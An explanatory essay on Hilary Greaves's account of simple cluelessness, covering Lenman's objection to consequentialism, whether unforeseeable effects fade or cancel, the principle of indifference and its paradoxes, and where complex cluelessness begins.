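# Simple cluelessness: Hilary Greaves on unforeseeable effects that cancel in expectation

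## Why might unforeseeable effects leave us unable to tell which act is better?

In moral philosophy, simple cluelessness is one kind of ignorance about which of two acts will turn out better. Almost any act changes the far future in ways that nobody can foresee. Cluelessness is simple when, for every way those changes could favour one act, there is an equally plausible corresponding way they could favour the other. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the term in *Cluelessness* (2016) and argued that this kind of ignorance does not impair decision-making. She contrasted it with complex cluelessness, where an agent has specific reasons of different kinds on each side and no clear way to weigh them.

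The worry arose about consequentialism, the view that the moral status of an act depends entirely on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. All consequences count, however far in the future. Since nobody knows them in advance, consequentialists usually reason with two notions from probability theory, credence and expected value. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a rescue attempt with a 0.25 chance of saving eight people and a 0.75 chance of saving nobody has an expected value of two lives saved.

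### Lenman's objection

James Lenman gave the worry its best-known form in his 2000 article "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". In one of his stories, which Derek Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so sparing her may have been a catastrophe when judged by its total consequences.

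This case is not unusual, because Richard could have spared almost anyone with the same result. As Shiller points out, Hitler had on the order of 2^100 lines of descent leading back to Angie's generation. That vastly exceeds the number of people then alive, so most people of the era who had any twentieth-century descendants were ancestors of Hitler.

Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, sets out Lenman's argument in three premises. First, nobody has any idea what an act's long-term effects will be. Second, according to consequentialism, those effects determine what people ought to do. Third, an adequate moral theory must guide action, so it cannot give people reasons they have no way of knowing. Lenman concludes that consequentialism is inadequate. The consequences an agent can know about, which he calls "visible", are very small compared with the "invisible" ones.

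MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009), a teaching handout, applies this problem to the Holocaust. The Holocaust changed who met whom and who had which children on an enormous scale, so its long-run consequences are as hidden as those of any other act. A consequentialist would then have to find it nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in initiating it. Yet it is not hard to tell at all, and the handout counts this against consequentialism.

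Lenman uses the D-Day landings to answer the suggestion that we should just go by the visible consequences, since they are all anyone has. In his example, commanders must choose between two beaches. One will turn out far better for the war, but they have no military reason to favour either. They know that landing at the first will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks this gives them at best an extremely weak reason to prefer the second. The economist Tyler Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, replaced the dog with a hundred civilians who will die at one beach and not at the other. Now the choice seems obvious, although the commanders know no more about the war than before. So Lenman's example seems to persuade at least partly because a dog's leg matters so little, and much less because the commanders know so little.

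### Which moral theories face the worry

Greaves argues that the problem arises for any plausible moral theory, whereas Lenman took it to be special to consequentialism. Any such theory, she says, treats the goodness of consequences as at least one important factor in deciding what to do and in judging what people have done. Someone whose theory also recognises rights or promises still needs to know which act has the better consequences before they can give that factor its weight. Chappell adds that moderate deontologists, who believe in moral constraints such as a ban on killing, usually allow people to break these constraints when the stakes are high enough, so they too need some idea of the stakes.

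Lenman tries to spare non-consequentialists this problem. He grants that invisible consequences very plausibly matter, but denies that they matter morally, any more than earthquakes or meteor strikes do. Chappell seems right to find this a strange use of "morally", since a decent person does care about earthquakes and would prefer fewer future dictators. Lenman's claim is more plausible if he means only that nobody should blame Richard for Hitler, but a consequentialist can agree with that. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, go further than Greaves and argue that hidden effects cause more trouble for non-consequentialists than for anyone else.

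### The old lady and the different child

Separating two senses of "better" clarifies what we are ignorant of. The objectively better act is the one whose actual consequences, over all time, would be better. Greaves calls it "objectively c-better", where "c" stands for "consequences". She first asks whether anyone can ever tell which act that is.

Greaves's example is deliberately trivial. Someone walking home from work stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach each later stretch of pavement at a slightly different time than they otherwise would have. They get in the way of different people, and so speed up or delay countless other journeys by a few seconds. Those people go on to have different chance meetings. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds makes it overwhelmingly likely that a different sperm fertilises the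 egg and a different child is born.

The effects of the act at the kerb now include the difference between what this child does in life and what the other child would have done, along with the further effects of that difference. The child may also have children, and will in any case disturb the timing of other people's lives. Greaves expects the number of changed identities to rise from one generation to the next.

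The argument depends mostly on the conception step, and MacAskill and Mogensen put figures on it. They say that with some 200 million sperm competing, a shift of a few milliseconds is enough to change which one fertilises the egg. They estimate that if the average person produces one child, an act has probably altered a conception once it has disturbed the timing of 700,000 days of people's lives. That looks cautious, because at one child per lifetime of about 28,000 days, 700,000 days would contain some 25 conceptions. They concede that a single drive to the supermarket may disturb fewer days than that. But if the drive very slightly changes the whole remaining course of one person's life, that alone will on average alter a conception.

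Changing which people are born might not make the world any better or worse. Tolstoy thought that impersonal forces drive history and that even great men make no difference. Cowen answers that the cluelessness argument needs only a very small number of people to matter. Without Hitler, Lenin and Mao, the twentieth century would probably have gone very differently. And the difference between one child's life and another's need not be historic to outweigh the good of helping an old lady across the road.

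So anyone who concludes from the foreseeable effects that helping her is objectively better must assume that the net effect of the unforeseeable ones would not reverse that verdict. Greaves calls this assumption non-reversal. She considers two ways of defending it and rejects both.

### Do distant effects fade?

One defence is that an act's effects shrink with time. G. E. Moore suggested it in 1903, in the *Principia Ethica* chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*. As time passes, Moore wrote, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act one chose, so the act's own contribution dwindles to "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". He offered this hesitantly, as something an investigation might one day prove, and admitted that without such a proof nobody has any rational ground for calling one act even probably right and another wrong. In 1973,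 J. J. C. Smart wrote without hesitation that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

Greaves answers both of them with her example of the old lady. Changing which child is conceived is a significant effect, and it multiplies over the generations instead of dying away like a ripple. Shiller remarks that Moore, who wrote when little was known about genetics, may not have understood how widely the effects of changing people's identities spread.

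Shiller nonetheless defends a newer version of the fading reply that is harder to dismiss. It requires that some events be truly a matter of chance. Each act then leads to a vast spread of possible futures with different probabilities, and Shiller argues that the spreads for two everyday acts will look almost alike. For example, suppose one coin is biased 98 per cent towards heads and another 98 per cent towards tails. We start with one of them, toss the same coin again whenever it lands the way it is biased, and switch coins whenever it doesn't. The hundredth toss matches the starting coin's bias a little under 51 per cent of the time, so the choice of starting coin hardly matters by then. On this view, Richard's mercy was necessary for Hitler to exist, but it may have barely changed the chance that the twentieth century would produce someone like him.

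Greaves assumes determinism, on which each precisely described act would lead to exactly one future, and says that dropping this assumption would complicate parts of the discussion without affecting its main points. Shiller gives some reason to think that dropping it does matter for the fading reply. But a small shift in probability can still make a large difference in expected value. An act that adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a war killing ten billion people causes ten deaths in expectation, which is much worse than failing to help an old lady across the road. Shiller's argument works only if the expected effects of such shifts are small compared with the foreseeable benefit, and Shiller does not compare the two.

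Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises another problem for the objective sense of "better". He imagines that the helper could have gone to the pub instead, which could have happened in many slightly different ways. Entering 17 milliseconds after a given second might lead to a line of saints, and entering a millisecond later to a line of monsters. Hájek concludes that even under determinism there is no fact about what would have followed from going to the pub, and so no fact about whether helping was better. Greaves's condition that the acts be precisely described avoids this problem, but it means comparing options far more specific than any that people actually choose between.

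### Do good and bad effects cancel?

The other defence of non-reversal accepts that distant effects are large and numerous, but holds that the good and bad ones very nearly cancel out. According to Greaves, Dale Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, finds this plausible but grants that no evidence supports it. Greaves also reads Cowen as accepting it, at least for "big" actions. Cowen's own text is more guarded. He says that random effects will sometimes cancel, but that "we cannot count on all or even most perturbations to cancel out", and he rests his case on the size of the near-term benefits.

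Greaves's objection comes from the theory of random walks. Suppose an act has n independent unforeseeable effects, each worth either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Some will almost certainly cancel, since the total will almost never come near +n or −n. But the average size of the total, ignoring its sign, is about √(2n/π), which grows without limit as n grows. For 10,000 effects it is about 80.

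If helping the old lady also has a foreseeable benefit of 1, the unforeseeable effects reverse the verdict exactly when their total, S, is −2 or less, because an even number of steps of +1 or −1 always sums to an even number. The probability that S is exactly 0 is about 0.008. The other 0.992 divides equally between positive and negative totals, so the probability of reversal is about 0.496. With 100 effects it would be about 0.46, and with a million about 0.4996.

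The cancellation reply probably appeals to people because they confuse an average with a total. As the number of effects grows, the average value per effect approaches zero (80 divided by 10,000 is 0.008), but the total tends to move further from zero. In the slides for a talk on the same argument, Greaves also distinguishes the mean of S, which is zero because positive and negative totals balance out on average, from its typical distance from zero, which is large.

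The model is crude because it treats effects as equal in size and independent, whereas real effects vary in size and one person's actions are connected. Correcting these simplifications does little to rescue the reply. If sizes vary, the largest effects dominate the total, and a small foreseeable benefit is even less likely to determine which act is better overall, unless effects shrink quickly with time, as in the ripples argument. If effects tend to reinforce one another, the total varies more widely. Effects would cancel only if later ones systematically worked against earlier ones, as when a driver gains a few seconds and then loses them at a red light. Nobody has shown that this happens over the course of history.

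### How much Greaves concedes

Greaves therefore concedes to Lenman that non-reversal holds in only about half of all cases, and that nobody can ever justifiably be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act is objectively better than another.

"Ever" is a little strong. In the same model of 10,000 effects, the unforeseeable effects would reverse a foreseeable benefit of 100 only about 16 per cent of the time. This partly supports Cowen's insistence on big benefits, which he takes to the extreme of a disaster that destroys 99.9999 per cent of the intelligent life in the universe. But reversal becomes more likely as the number of effects grows, and with a million of them, the chance of reversing a benefit of 100 is about 46 per cent. Everyday acts have consequences for millennia, so we can almost never tell which of them is better. Looking at kinds of act does not help much either.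 Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences. In the model, too, helping old ladies across the road comes out ahead about 504 times in 1,000, but that tendency tells us almost nothing about how any one crossing will turn out.

All of this concerns the objective sense of "better". The subjectively better act is the one with the higher expected value on the agent's credences when deciding, and an act that is very likely to be objectively better can be subjectively much worse. Chappell compares saving one life for certain with a 10 per cent chance of saving a million. The certain rescue is 90 per cent likely to turn out better, but the gamble has an expected value of 100,000 lives and is by far the better choice in the subjective sense. An agent who is no more than 50 per cent confident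 that either act is objectively better may therefore still know which is subjectively better. Greaves holds that this is true of the old lady's case. Her argument relies on a principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in rival propositions when there is no more reason to believe one than another.

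## Why would symmetric effects drop out of expected value?

Suppose we are choosing between two acts, A1 and A2, and either might lead to one of two distant effects, E1 and E2. A1 might lead to E1 and A2 to E2, or A1 might lead to E2 and A2 to E1. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that when the effects are unforeseeable, we have no particular reason to expect one pairing rather than the other. It then seems plausible that any rational agent has exactly the same credence in both.

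The rest is arithmetic. Let p be the agent's credence in the first pairing and q their credence in the second, and let v1 and v2 be the values of E1 and E2. If the first pairing holds, these effects make A1 better than A2 by v1 − v2. If the second holds, they make it better by v2 − v1, which is the same amount with the opposite sign. Their contribution to the difference in expected value between the acts is therefore

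p(v1 − v2) + q(v2 − v1) = (p − q)(v1 − v2).

When p = q this is zero, however much E1 and E2 differ in value. The two credences need not add up to 1, because the agent may also think that the choice makes no difference to which effect occurs. Since expected values add, a finite number of effects that each contribute zero also contribute zero in total, even if the effects depend on one another.

In one of Greaves's examples, helping an old lady across the road leads to an additional murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. Suppose the dictator would kill ten million people, and we have a credence of one in a billion that helping would produce this dictator and walking on would not. This possibility adds 0.01 expected deaths to helping. But if we think it equally likely that walking on would produce the dictator and helping would not, that possibility subtracts 0.01 expected deaths.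 The two cancel, so the old lady's safe crossing determines which option has the higher expected value.

The credences have to be very close for the effects to cancel. If the first were 1.1 in a billion, helping would lead to a net expected loss of 0.001 lives. Assuming that each victim loses forty years, that is about two weeks of life, which is probably worth more than help crossing the road.

Estimating the expected value of each act would be a massive task, but to compare two acts we only need the difference between their expected values. Greaves uses this point against Fred Feldman, who argued in 2006 that we are even more clueless about subjective betterness than about objective betterness, because we would have to estimate each act's expected value.

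### Cancelling in expectation and cancelling in fact

Good and bad effects can cancel in expectation even though, by the random-walk argument, they are very unlikely to cancel in fact. Norcross (1990) illustrates the difference in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*. A dictator lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner named Smith lives or dies. The fate of a second prisoner, Jones, depends on that decision and on a coin toss whose result the visitor never learns. On heads Jones shares Smith's fate, and on tails he gets the opposite. Choosing life for Smith then saves 1.5 lives in expectation, and choosing death saves 0.5. If a third prisoner's fate depends on Smith's in the same way, through a separate coin toss, the figures become 2 and 1. The difference is still one life, although there is now a one-in-four chance that sparing Smith results in one more death than condemning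 him.

Norcross then imagines seven million other prisoners. If each has a separate coin, sparing Smith saves an expected 3,500,001 people and the other choice saves an expected 3,500,000. On average, the coin tosses will make one choice or the other better by about 2,100 lives, and the chance that sparing Smith turns out worse is about 49.98 per cent. So the visitor has almost no idea which choice will save more people, but Norcross still seems clearly right that the visitor should spare Smith.

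Lenman would call the reason to spare Smith extremely weak compared with everything else at stake. Chappell replies that the strength of a reason depends on the absolute size of what is at stake, so one life matters just as much when seven million others are in doubt. Lenman also thinks it is sophistry to treat an expected value of zero the same way whether it reflects total ignorance or knowledge that nothing important will follow. Chappell agrees that the two situations differ, but thinks the difference should affect our attitudes. Someone who is ignorant of enormous effects should feel much more anguish and badly want more information. If no more information is available, the choice between the acts stays the same.

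Greaves summarises her result by saying that an act's expected value depends entirely on its foreseeable effects, but the derivation establishes this only for differences in expected value between acts. Each of the visitor's options has an expected value of at least 3.5 million lives. Nearly all of that value comes from the coins, which add the same amount to both options.

### What counts as foreseeable

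We normally call an effect foreseeable if we can predict it with reasonable confidence. Greaves starts with that meaning but widens it in a footnote to *Cluelessness* when she turns to expected value. Foreseeable effects then include any that we have clear overall reason to think more likely if we do one act rather than another, even if they are extremely unlikely either way. For example, a driver who glances at a phone for two seconds will almost certainly not kill anyone, but the glance clearly raises the chance of a death, so a death counts as a foreseeable effect.

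This makes part of Greaves's result true by definition. If we discover a clear reason to think that an act makes a future dictator more likely, the dictator becomes a foreseeable effect, and the claim about unforeseeable effects still holds. The result also doesn't mean we can ignore the far future. An act that clearly lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion has a foreseeable effect in Greaves's sense, and that effect may matter more than everything else the act does.

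If an agent has no overall reason to think an effect likelier on one act than the other, the definition does not settle whether she must give it equal credence on both acts. Settling that requires a further principle about rational belief. The definition also does not settle which real effects are symmetric and which give rise to complex cluelessness.

The definition also makes what counts as foreseeable depend on what the agent has looked into. Jay (2020), in *Subjective Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable*, argues that if consequentialists adopt a principle of indifference to unforeseeable effects, either it becomes indeterminate which acts are permissible, or permissibility varies arbitrarily. An agent may have time to investigate only one of two remote effects. If the findings would favour different acts, what the agent ought to do depends on which effect they happened to investigate.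 Forschler (2022), in *Reply to Jay on Subjective Consequentialism and Deontic Variance*, answers that this variation is harmless and results from what may be the best strategy for agents with limited knowledge and time. This reply seems right at least for subjective betterness, which depends on the agent's credences and so varies with what the agent has learned.

### The principle of indifference

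In Norcross's example, the equal probabilities come from coin tosses. Norcross concedes that our situation regarding the future is not exactly like this. No coin toss links the old lady to a dictator, so Greaves bases equal credences on the principle of indifference instead.

*Cluelessness* states the principle for any number of propositions. Let Q1, …, Qn be mutually exclusive and evidentially symmetric, meaning that the agent has no more reason to believe one than another, and let Q be the proposition that one of them is true. Then C(Qi | Q) = C(Qj | Q) for every i and j and every rationally permissible credence function C. Supposing that one of them is true, the agent must think each equally likely.

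Lenman objects that the expected-value argument needs the principle of indifference, which he says is false. Greaves agrees that the argument needs something like it. She imagines an agent who admits to having no reason to favour either pairing, but who is arbitrarily 0.9 confident in one of them. In the dictator example, this agent might split a total credence of two in a billion into 1.8 in a billion that helping produces the dictator and 0.2 in a billion that walking on does. Helping then loses 0.016 lives in expectation, or nearly eight months of life, so the agent leaves the old lady at the kerb. These credences obey the laws of probability, so we can't criticise them without some form of the principle of indifference.

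### The problem of multiple partitions

The principle gives conflicting answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that its cover is a single colour. If we divide the possibilities into red and not red, our credence in red should be 1/2. If we divide them into the n possible colours, it should be 1/n.

In *Problems for Probability*, Norton traces the book example to John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle in 1921 and immediately warned that it may lead to contradictions. The first method gives red, black and blue a probability of 1/2 each. These sum to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities cannot sum to more than 1.

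We might try to avoid this by always using the finest division available. If we divide the results for two coins into no heads, one head and two heads, each gets a probability of 1/3. But there are two ways to get one head, so the finer division has four outcomes, each with a probability of 1/4. Norton replies that 1/4 is correct for tossed coins because we know the tosses were fair and independent. If we know only that two coins are on display, a collector may have arranged them to show one of each side. Colours have no finest division, since we can split any band of the spectrum into narrower bands.

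The problem is worse for continuous quantities. Visible light has wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, so if we spread our credence evenly over wavelength, the band from 400 to 500 gets 1/3. But we could also describe light by its frequency, which is inversely proportional to wavelength. The same band runs from 600 to 750 terahertz, out of a visible range of about 430 to 750, so if we spread our credence evenly over frequency, it gets about 0.47. We have no more reason to spread our credence evenly over wavelength than over frequency.

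Greaves is not very worried about the book example. Whether turquoise counts as a separate colour is arbitrary, so neither division is especially natural, and perhaps the principle does not apply there. She accepts that this reply fails for continuous quantities, which often have several natural measures. Many philosophers have concluded that we should abandon the principle. Roger White suggests instead that we are too quick to call propositions evidentially symmetric. Greaves sets this suggestion aside because the dispute would change little, since we would still have to say which propositions deserve equal credence.

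### Greaves's restricted principle

Greaves replies that the paradox refutes only the unrestricted principle. Almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation, so the failure of the general version shows very little about narrower ones. In her slides, she says that some restricted versions are true, that we can recognise some of the cases they cover even though we can't yet formulate the principles themselves, and that the case of the old lady is one of these.

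She supports the first step with coin tosses and medical trials. If all you know is that someone is about to flip a coin, any credence in heads other than 1/2 seems unacceptably arbitrary. A critic could say that we are relying on our experience of coins, but that objection doesn't apply to an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in which only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed a murder. Without further evidence, it seems irrational to be confident that the gardener did it, and it is hard to say why without some principle of indifference. However, Schwarz asks only for "roughly equal" credences, which are not enough for the effects to cancel when any difference is multiplied by ten million lives.

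The medical example gives Greaves less support than she thinks. She points out that we can draw conclusions from trial results only given some prior credences, and that the standard procedure is to start with a "flat" prior, which treats the possibilities evenly. So someone who rejected all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. This argument assumes the Bayesian view of what trials are for, which she acknowledges is controversial. The estimate also depends on which quantity the prior is flat over, as in the wavelength problem. Suppose that seven out of ten patients recover on a new drug. A prior flat over the recovery rate gives an estimate of about 67 per cent, while one flat over the logarithm of the odds of recovery gives 70 per cent. The choice matters little in medicine, because with 700 recoveries out of 1,000 both priors give 70.0 per cent. But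 we will never have such data on whether helping old ladies leads to dictators.

The mirror-image stories are a better argument for equal credence. Greaves says that any story in which helping leads to a dictator has a precise and equally plausible counterpart in which walking on leads to one, and she thinks it intuitively clear that the two deserve equal credence. We can add that the book paradox arises because we split "not red" into many colours but leave "red" whole. If we split "helping leads to a dictator" by the dictator's birthplace, we can split "walking on leads to a dictator" the same way, so the two sides still match. Changing the scale on which we measure the number of victims also affects both sides alike. Schwarz proposes giving equal prior credence to propositions that are equally simple and specific, which would plausibly cover these stories too.

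This gives a reason for exact equality, but only where the symmetry is exact. We know some of the ways helping differs from walking on, such as that helping delays a few cars. The stories are symmetric only if nothing we know about these differences gives us reason to think one act is more likely than the other to lead to a future dictator.

Norton's diagnosis of the paradox suggests a deeper objection. Norton accepts that if we have no reason to prefer one possibility to another, we should not prefer it, but he rejects the step from there to equal probabilities. On his account, complete ignorance gives the same support to every possibility that logic leaves open. "Exactly one of the two coins shows heads" gets no more support than "the first shows heads and the second tails", although the former is true in more cases. Probabilities cannot work like this, because the probability of "exactly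 one" is the sum of the probabilities of the two ways it can happen. If we are this ignorant about the distant future, then p and q are not probabilities, and the derivation does not apply. We could still treat the two pairings alike, but we would need some rule other than maximising expected value to conclude that we should help.

### Can we manage without a defence of the principle?

Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is more pessimistic than Greaves about defending the principle, but argues that this hardly matters. Under her version, we should treat unforeseeable consequences as cancelling out, and so as neutral in value. She says that we cannot defend the principle independently, but that practical rationality requires it, so anyone who abandons it must abandon all of rationality along with consequentialism. She compares her position to P. F. Strawson's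 view of induction, on which reasoning from past experience is simply part of being rational.

Mason seems right that the problem spreads this far. Someone who chooses a holiday purely out of self-interest also assumes that unforeseeable accidents and chance meetings do not favour either destination. This is a good reply to Lenman, who wanted an objection to consequentialism in particular. It is weaker as support for the principle, because a sceptic could agree that we cannot avoid reasoning this way and still doubt that it is justified.

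Chappell thinks that we need no principle of indifference. Suppose someone objects to saving a child because the child might be an ancestor of a future Hitler. According to Chappell, that is no reason against saving the child unless doing so raises the risk of a future Hitler, and the burden is on the objector to show that it does. Chappell regards Greaves's reply as stronger than his own. He argues that we may reasonably leave our estimate of expected value unchanged, whereas she argues that we are rationally required to.

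The burden-of-proof reply works well against the agent with a credence of 0.9, who posits a difference and admits having no reason for it. But the reply seems to rely on a weak form of the principle, namely that we should treat possibilities alike unless we have a reason to distinguish them. Norton accepts this weak form but rejects the further step that Chappell would need to get from it to p = q.

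### Hájek's alternative

Hájek is sceptical of Greaves's appeal to indifference even in simple cases, but reaches similar verdicts using objective chances. These are probabilities that don't depend on anyone's state of mind, such as the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour. Chances are often much more stable than outcomes. Whether a coin lands heads depends on exactly how someone tosses it, but the chance of heads stays at 1/2. Similarly, Hájek thinks that arriving at the pub a millisecond later may change who is born, but makes no or almost no difference to the chance of a future Hitler.

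Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, an agent who knows the chance of something should have a credence equal to that chance, and an agent who doesn't know it should average over the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it. To choose between two acts, the agent need only know which has the higher expected value. For example, we know that leaving after rush hour reduces the expected time of a drive across the city, even if we have no idea how long the drive will take.

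Hájek illustrates this with a quincunx, a vertical board with rows of pegs. Balls dropped from the top bounce left or right off the pegs and collect in bins at the bottom. Nobody can predict where a particular ball will land, but a large number almost always form a bell shape centred below the point of release. If we move that point to the left, the bell moves to the left. Hájek thinks the chances of good and bad consequences often behave the same way. We can be almost certain that serial killing has worse expected consequences than donating to Oxfam, without knowing what either will lead to.

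The board also shows why scatter does not matter. Suppose each peg moves the ball half a space left or right with equal chance. A ball typically ends up about 5 spaces from the centre after 100 rows, and about 50 after 10,000. But moving the release point by one space moves the average landing point by one space in both cases. The scatter corresponds to the unforeseeable effects of an act, and the shift corresponds to its foreseeable benefit.

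This works because the pegs affect a ball in the same way wherever it is on the board. If the pegs on one side were slightly bent, a small initial shift could grow, or even reverse. Burch-Brown's statistical argument in *Clues for Consequentialists* has a similar limitation. She notes that we must be able to treat the events as if they had an underlying probability distribution, and that it is hard to specify when small influences wash out. Hájek grants that the stability of chances is a little harder to support for everyday acts than for coins.

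In the old lady example, even a tiny difference to the chances matters. If helping her raised the chance of the dictator by just one in ten billion, the expected loss would again be 0.001 lives, or about two weeks of life. We don't know whether helping her raises the chance by that much, lowers it by that much or leaves it unchanged, so under the Principal Principle we should average over these possibilities. The average is zero if we think a rise is exactly as likely as an equal fall. Hájek has no obvious way to justify that assumption without the kind of indifference he doubts.

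## Where does simple cluelessness end and complex cluelessness begin?

In the old lady's case, the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation because every story in which they favor one act is matched by an equally plausible story in which they favor the other. Greaves thinks that many other choices lack this balance. *Cluelessness* calls a choice between two acts complex when we have some reasons to expect that the unforeseeable effects of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better, we have other reasons to expect the same of the other act, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

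### Bednets and population

Greaves's main example comes from effective altruism, the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. The Against Malaria Foundation gives away insecticide-treated bednets, and when she wrote, charity evaluators consistently ranked it at or near the top for good done per dollar. The standard calculation counted only the malaria deaths that the nets prevent among children under five, and that benefit alone put the charity ahead of most others.

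A child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and may have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents have, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Even if the population ends up larger, it is unclear whether this is good or bad. If overpopulation is a serious enough problem, the harm to everyone else could exceed the benefit to the child. Greaves thinks we can neither dismiss this possibility nor be confident of it. She also mentions Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments in poor countries provide less and their citizens demand less.

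Small changes in these judgements can reverse the verdict. Suppose that saving a child has a direct value of 1, and that the effects through population are worth either +100 or −100. Suppose also that we are 60 per cent confident that saving children makes the population larger rather than smaller and, independently, 55 per cent confident that a larger population is better. The population effects are then 51 per cent likely to be good, so they add 2 to the expected value, for a total of 3. If we lower the 55 per cent to 45, they subtract 2 and the total is −1. It is hard to see what evidence could help us choose between 55 and 45.

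### Why inconclusive arguments do not cancel

Greaves argues that the principle of indifference doesn't extend to this case. There are arguments on both sides and neither side wins, but this symmetry exists only in a very general description of the case. She compares it with moving a hand to the left, which might disturb the air, cause a hurricane in Bangladesh and eventually lead to an uprising and democratic reforms. Keeping the hand still might do exactly the same, and we can tell that story by swapping the acts in the first one. But we can't turn an argument that the world is overpopulated into an argument that it is underpopulated by swapping two words. The arguments rely on different evidence, so a discovery could weaken one without affecting the other.

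Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its negation whenever the arguments are inconclusive. The paradox of the book covers suggests why. The arguments are inconclusive about whether the world is overpopulated, and about whether it is overpopulated by at least a billion people. If we gave both claims a credence of 1/2, we would have to give zero credence to the world being overpopulated by fewer than a billion people, which is absurd.

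### Everyday choices

Greaves admits that her three conditions also apply to many decisions outside charity, such as whether a government should go to war, or which job to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine. But most people make such choices without feeling clueless, and Greaves regards constant paralysis over them as close to an illness. She concludes that either would-be donors are making too much of their discomfort, or her conditions do not identify its source.

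Part of the explanation may be that people usually judge these choices by a much narrower standard. Max Daniel suggested this in an October 2019 comment on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a post by Pablo (2019) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone whose job turns out badly for them will notice and can quit, but someone who rescues a drowning child can do nothing about it if the child grows up to be a dictator. Effects on our own lives also have only a few decades to build up. Daniel's example of a hard question about self-interest is whether a daily can of Coke Zero shortens one's life, and he is uncertain about the answer but not clueless.

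This helps explain why choosing a job feels manageable. But if we judge that choice by all its consequences, as consequentialists do, it seems as complex as buying bednets. Greaves's symmetry-based defence of consequentialism therefore covers fewer decisions than the old lady's case might suggest.

### Is even the old lady's case simple?

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction fails altogether because simple cases turn out to be complex on close inspection. Old ladies may tell their grandchildren about a stranger's kindness to encourage them to help others. Children brought up this way may become more charitable and, as adults, more sympathetic to effective altruism. Greaves treats effective altruist giving as a complex case, so helping the old lady has complex effects too. Yim expects social science to discover systematic effects of most acts that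 affect other people, and thinks at least one link in each chain of effects is likely to be complex.

Yim offers the grandchildren as something research might show one day. A forum user, MichaelA, commenting on Pablo's post in January 2020, gave a better reason to take such stories seriously now. People who see or hear about an act of kindness may come to think of kindness as more normal and behave accordingly. The opposite effect, that seeing someone help makes people think of unkindness as more normal, is clearly less plausible. MichaelA also gave a reason on the other side, which is that kinder people may give more to charities that save lives, which may increase the population, and that may raise the risk of human extinction. MichaelA considers both stories extremely unlikely, but thinks they differ from the bednet case only in degree.

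Other users tried to find a clearer example. In November 2020 Charlotte proposed a choice between helping the old lady on a Monday and helping her on a Tuesday. MichaelA replied that people use social media more on Tuesdays, so a good deed is slightly more likely to reach an audience then. jackmalde defended Greaves's distinction in *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism* and, in the discussion there, proposed a choice between two chairs. MichaelA answered that one chair might be closer, or nearer to a conversation, or slightly older and so more likely to have splinters. jackmalde then specified that the chairs look the same at first glance and that it isn't worth looking again. This seems a fair reply, because evidential symmetry depends on the agent's reasons, not on whether the chairs really are identical.

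Even a visible difference between the chairs would not make this a case of complex cluelessness. If one looks older, we have a clear reason to think it more likely to cause a splinter, so the splinter counts as a foreseeable effect in Greaves's wide sense. But we know as little about what a splinter will lead to in three hundred years as about what its absence will lead to, whereas the stories about kindness and population give us specific reasons to expect one kind of future over another.

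It therefore seems better to apply the distinction to effects than to whole acts. Helping the old lady changes who is born, and those effects look symmetric. It may also make people slightly kinder or more generous, which looks like an asymmetric effect. Yim and MichaelA are right that the case is not purely simple. This doesn't show that there is no distinction, but Greaves does need the asymmetric effects to be very small.

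### How small is small enough?

Let b be the foreseeable benefit of an act. As before, p and q are our credences in the two ways of pairing the acts with a pair of distant effects, whose values are v1 and v2. If we don't know which of the credences should be larger, the benefit is sure to survive only if

|p − q| × |v1 − v2| < b.

With a benefit of 1 and effects that differ in value by a billion, the credences must agree to within one in a billion.

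This condition is harder to meet when the effects are more likely. If one pairing has a credence of half in a billion and the other has a credence of zero, the condition still holds. But if each has a credence of about 0.4, they must match to about nine decimal places. The limit also tightens with more effects. If there are 10,000 effects of this size and all the differences point the same way, each pair of credences must agree to within one in ten trillion. If the directions vary independently, the differences partly cancel, and a typical limit is about one in a hundred billion. Nobody can compare credences this finely by introspection, so we need an argument that they are exactly equal, such as the argument from mirror images.

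Where that argument fails, we can't dismiss a story just because it is unlikely. Suppose that helping the old lady has a one in 100,000 chance of turning a grandchild into a donor who saves ten lives. That adds 0.0001 lives in expectation, or about a day and a half if each life saved is forty years long. If the population effects are a hundred times as large, as in the bednet calculation, they add or subtract about five months of life. If the chance that they are good is 51 per cent, they add about three days in expectation, and if it is 49 per cent, they subtract about three days. Either amount is probably larger than the benefit of help crossing the road.

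Greaves's defenders could reply that a tiny asymmetry of unknown direction is itself symmetric. Suppose we are sure that a full investigation would show that p and q should differ by a small amount d. If the difference is equally likely to favour either act, its average is zero. Our present credences should match the average of those we expect to have later, so p and q should be equal now, and the effects still cancel.

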